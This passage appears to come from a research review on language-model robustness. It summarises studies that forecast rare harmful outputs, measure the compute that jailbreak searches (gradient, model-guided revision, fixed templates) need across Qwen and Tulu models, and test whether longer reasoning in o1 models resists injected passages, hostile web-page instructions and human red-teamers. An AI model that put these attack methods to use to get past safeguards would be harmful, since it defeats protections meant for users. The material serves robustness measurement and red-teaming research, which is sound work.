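The number of inputs that still have not failed after many attempts depends on how many have very low failure probabilities. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study the other end of the distribution, the inputs most likely to fail. They use a sample of a few hundred inputs to estimate how likely the worst input among many thousands is to fail.

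For each query, they measure p, the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be positive even if no sampled response shows the behaviour. They convert p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls roughly in a straight line as ψ rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it to higher scores.

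The straight line means that −log p for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a failure probability of 0.1%, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 1%. −log p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase, the failure probability will be 4.6% for the worst query in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000. A developer could therefore predict a serious failure without having observed one.

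Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models, looking for dangerous information. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all sample sizes. Some of the others missed by much more, since the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to the whole sample.

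Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific response, which takes little compute. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled many responses to each query and counted those that contained useful information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would fail more than half the time.

The method assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the sample, and the researchers tested it only up to about a thousandfold increase. It does not cover an attacker who adapts. For a consistency check, it would need a measure of how close each set of questions comes to producing a violation, such as the probability that repeated answers will conflict.

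### Search cost by model size and training stage

If a search will probably succeed eventually, how much effort it takes matters more than whether it succeeds. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures this effort in floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps. This allows comparisons between attacks that use very different amounts of computation per attempt.

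They used three kinds of attack: a search guided by the target model's gradients, a search in which a second model uses the target's response to revise each attempt, and a set of fixed templates. The table shows the results for three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 on 200 harmful requests. Each cell gives the average computation, in trillions of operations, needed to succeed on half the requests, followed by the share of requests on which the attack succeeded within ten steps.

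| Model size | Gradient search | Revision by a second model | Fixed templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 20 / 99% | 16 / 99% | 8 / 99% |
| 3 billion | 174 / 81% | 34 / 97% | 13 / 98% |
| 7 billion | 400 / 73% | 39 / 97% | 23 / 94% |

The gradient search needed 20 times as much computation against the largest model as against the smallest. Most of that increase comes from the size of the target, because the computation includes running the target and the largest model is about 15 times the size of the smallest. The search's success rate is better evidence that larger models resist it more, since it fell from 99% to 73%. The success rates of the other two attacks hardly fell.

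Ehghaghi and colleagues see this as consistent with earlier work by Howe and co-authors, who found that increasing a model's size alone does not reliably make it more robust, and that giving the attacker more computation predictably makes attacks more successful.

An attacker can also run the compute-intensive part of the search on a model other than the target. Results from a gradient search on the smallest Qwen 2.5 model succeeded on 15% of the requests when applied to Qwen 3 with 8 billion parameters. Searching longer on the small model soon stopped raising this rate. Like the Go adversary, which won a few games against engines it had never trained on, the attack lost most of its effectiveness when transferred.

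Comparing training stages of the same model holds model size constant. The researchers attacked Tulu 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, at four successive stages of its training. The table gives the share of requests that succeeded within ten steps.

| Training stage | Gradient search | Revision by a second model | Fixed templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
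| After training on example responses | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| After training on preferences between responses | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 54% | 79% | 90% |

The first stage of further training made the model much harder to attack, but the later stages reversed part of that gain. The computation needed for the fixed templates to succeed on half the requests rose from 9 trillion operations to 52 trillion, then fell to 41 trillion and then 26 trillion. A tester who measured the model after the first stage would have overestimated how well the finished model resists attack.

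Safety training can also help against one search and hurt against another. The revising attack had a 75% success rate against a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 trained to resist harmful requests, down from 98% against the ordinary version. But the gradient search succeeded on 67% of requests against the safety-trained version, up from 36%. The researchers suggest that the training used natural-language attacks, which look very different from those a gradient search finds.

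These models are small by current standards. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three much stronger models from Anthropic. It found that fixed jailbreak attempts almost never succeeded, that adaptive ones succeeded more often, and that newer releases were not always more resistant.

### Search cost and reasoning time

A reasoning model can spend more computation on a question without any change to its network, so reasoning time is the closest equivalent of a game engine's visits. *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, January 2025) varied the reasoning time of two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them to resist adversarial attacks.

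One group of tests is close to a consistency check. The models received an arithmetic or mathematics problem and a marked passage, with instructions to ignore the passage. The attacker controlled the passage and tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer. The passage should not affect the answer, so if the model can solve the problem on its own, a successful attack means that it gives contradictory answers with and without the passage.

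Longer passages made the attack more successful, but for any fixed length, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The researchers found a similar decline when they placed hostile instructions on a web page that the model had to read, and in many tests where an attacking program could adapt over up to 25 attempts. They contrast this with making models larger, which Howe and co-authors found helped only modestly and unreliably without training against attacks.

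The benefit had several exceptions:

- In some tasks, a little more reasoning at first made the attack more successful. The researchers think that the model needed a minimum of reasoning to carry out what the attacker wanted.
- More reasoning hardly helped against the adaptive program when the safety rules were ambiguous. The program succeeded within a few attempts at every level. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the rules and the automatic grader, because some of the successful requests asked for information that the rules allowed.
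- Some attacks made the model reason less, which removed part of its protection. This worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview.
- Long reasoning was not always productive. At all but the lowest setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases.
- An attacker who could directly alter the model's internal representation of the input still often succeeded at the highest levels tested. Ordinary users don't have this kind of access.

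The decline towards zero resembles what happened when Lan and colleagues gave KataGo more visits against their meaningless stones. But in Go, an adversary trained against deep search could still win. A program with 25 attempts is a much weaker test than such an adversary, so the result does not show that enough reasoning would stop a stronger search.

OpenAI measured more directly how much effort a search takes, in tests with people. Forty testers tried to make o1-preview break its safety rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They continued until they had 20 successful prompts for each level, and then tried those prompts at the other levels.

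| Reasoning level | Lowest | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

More reasoning made o1-preview harder to break, but testers could still do it in a couple of dozen attempts. They needed about twice as many attempts at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest. With only 20 successes per level, even that doubling is uncertain, and the differences between the three middle levels could easily be chance. Prompts that had worked at another level succeeded about half as often at the top three levels as at the lowest, and the top three differed little from each other.
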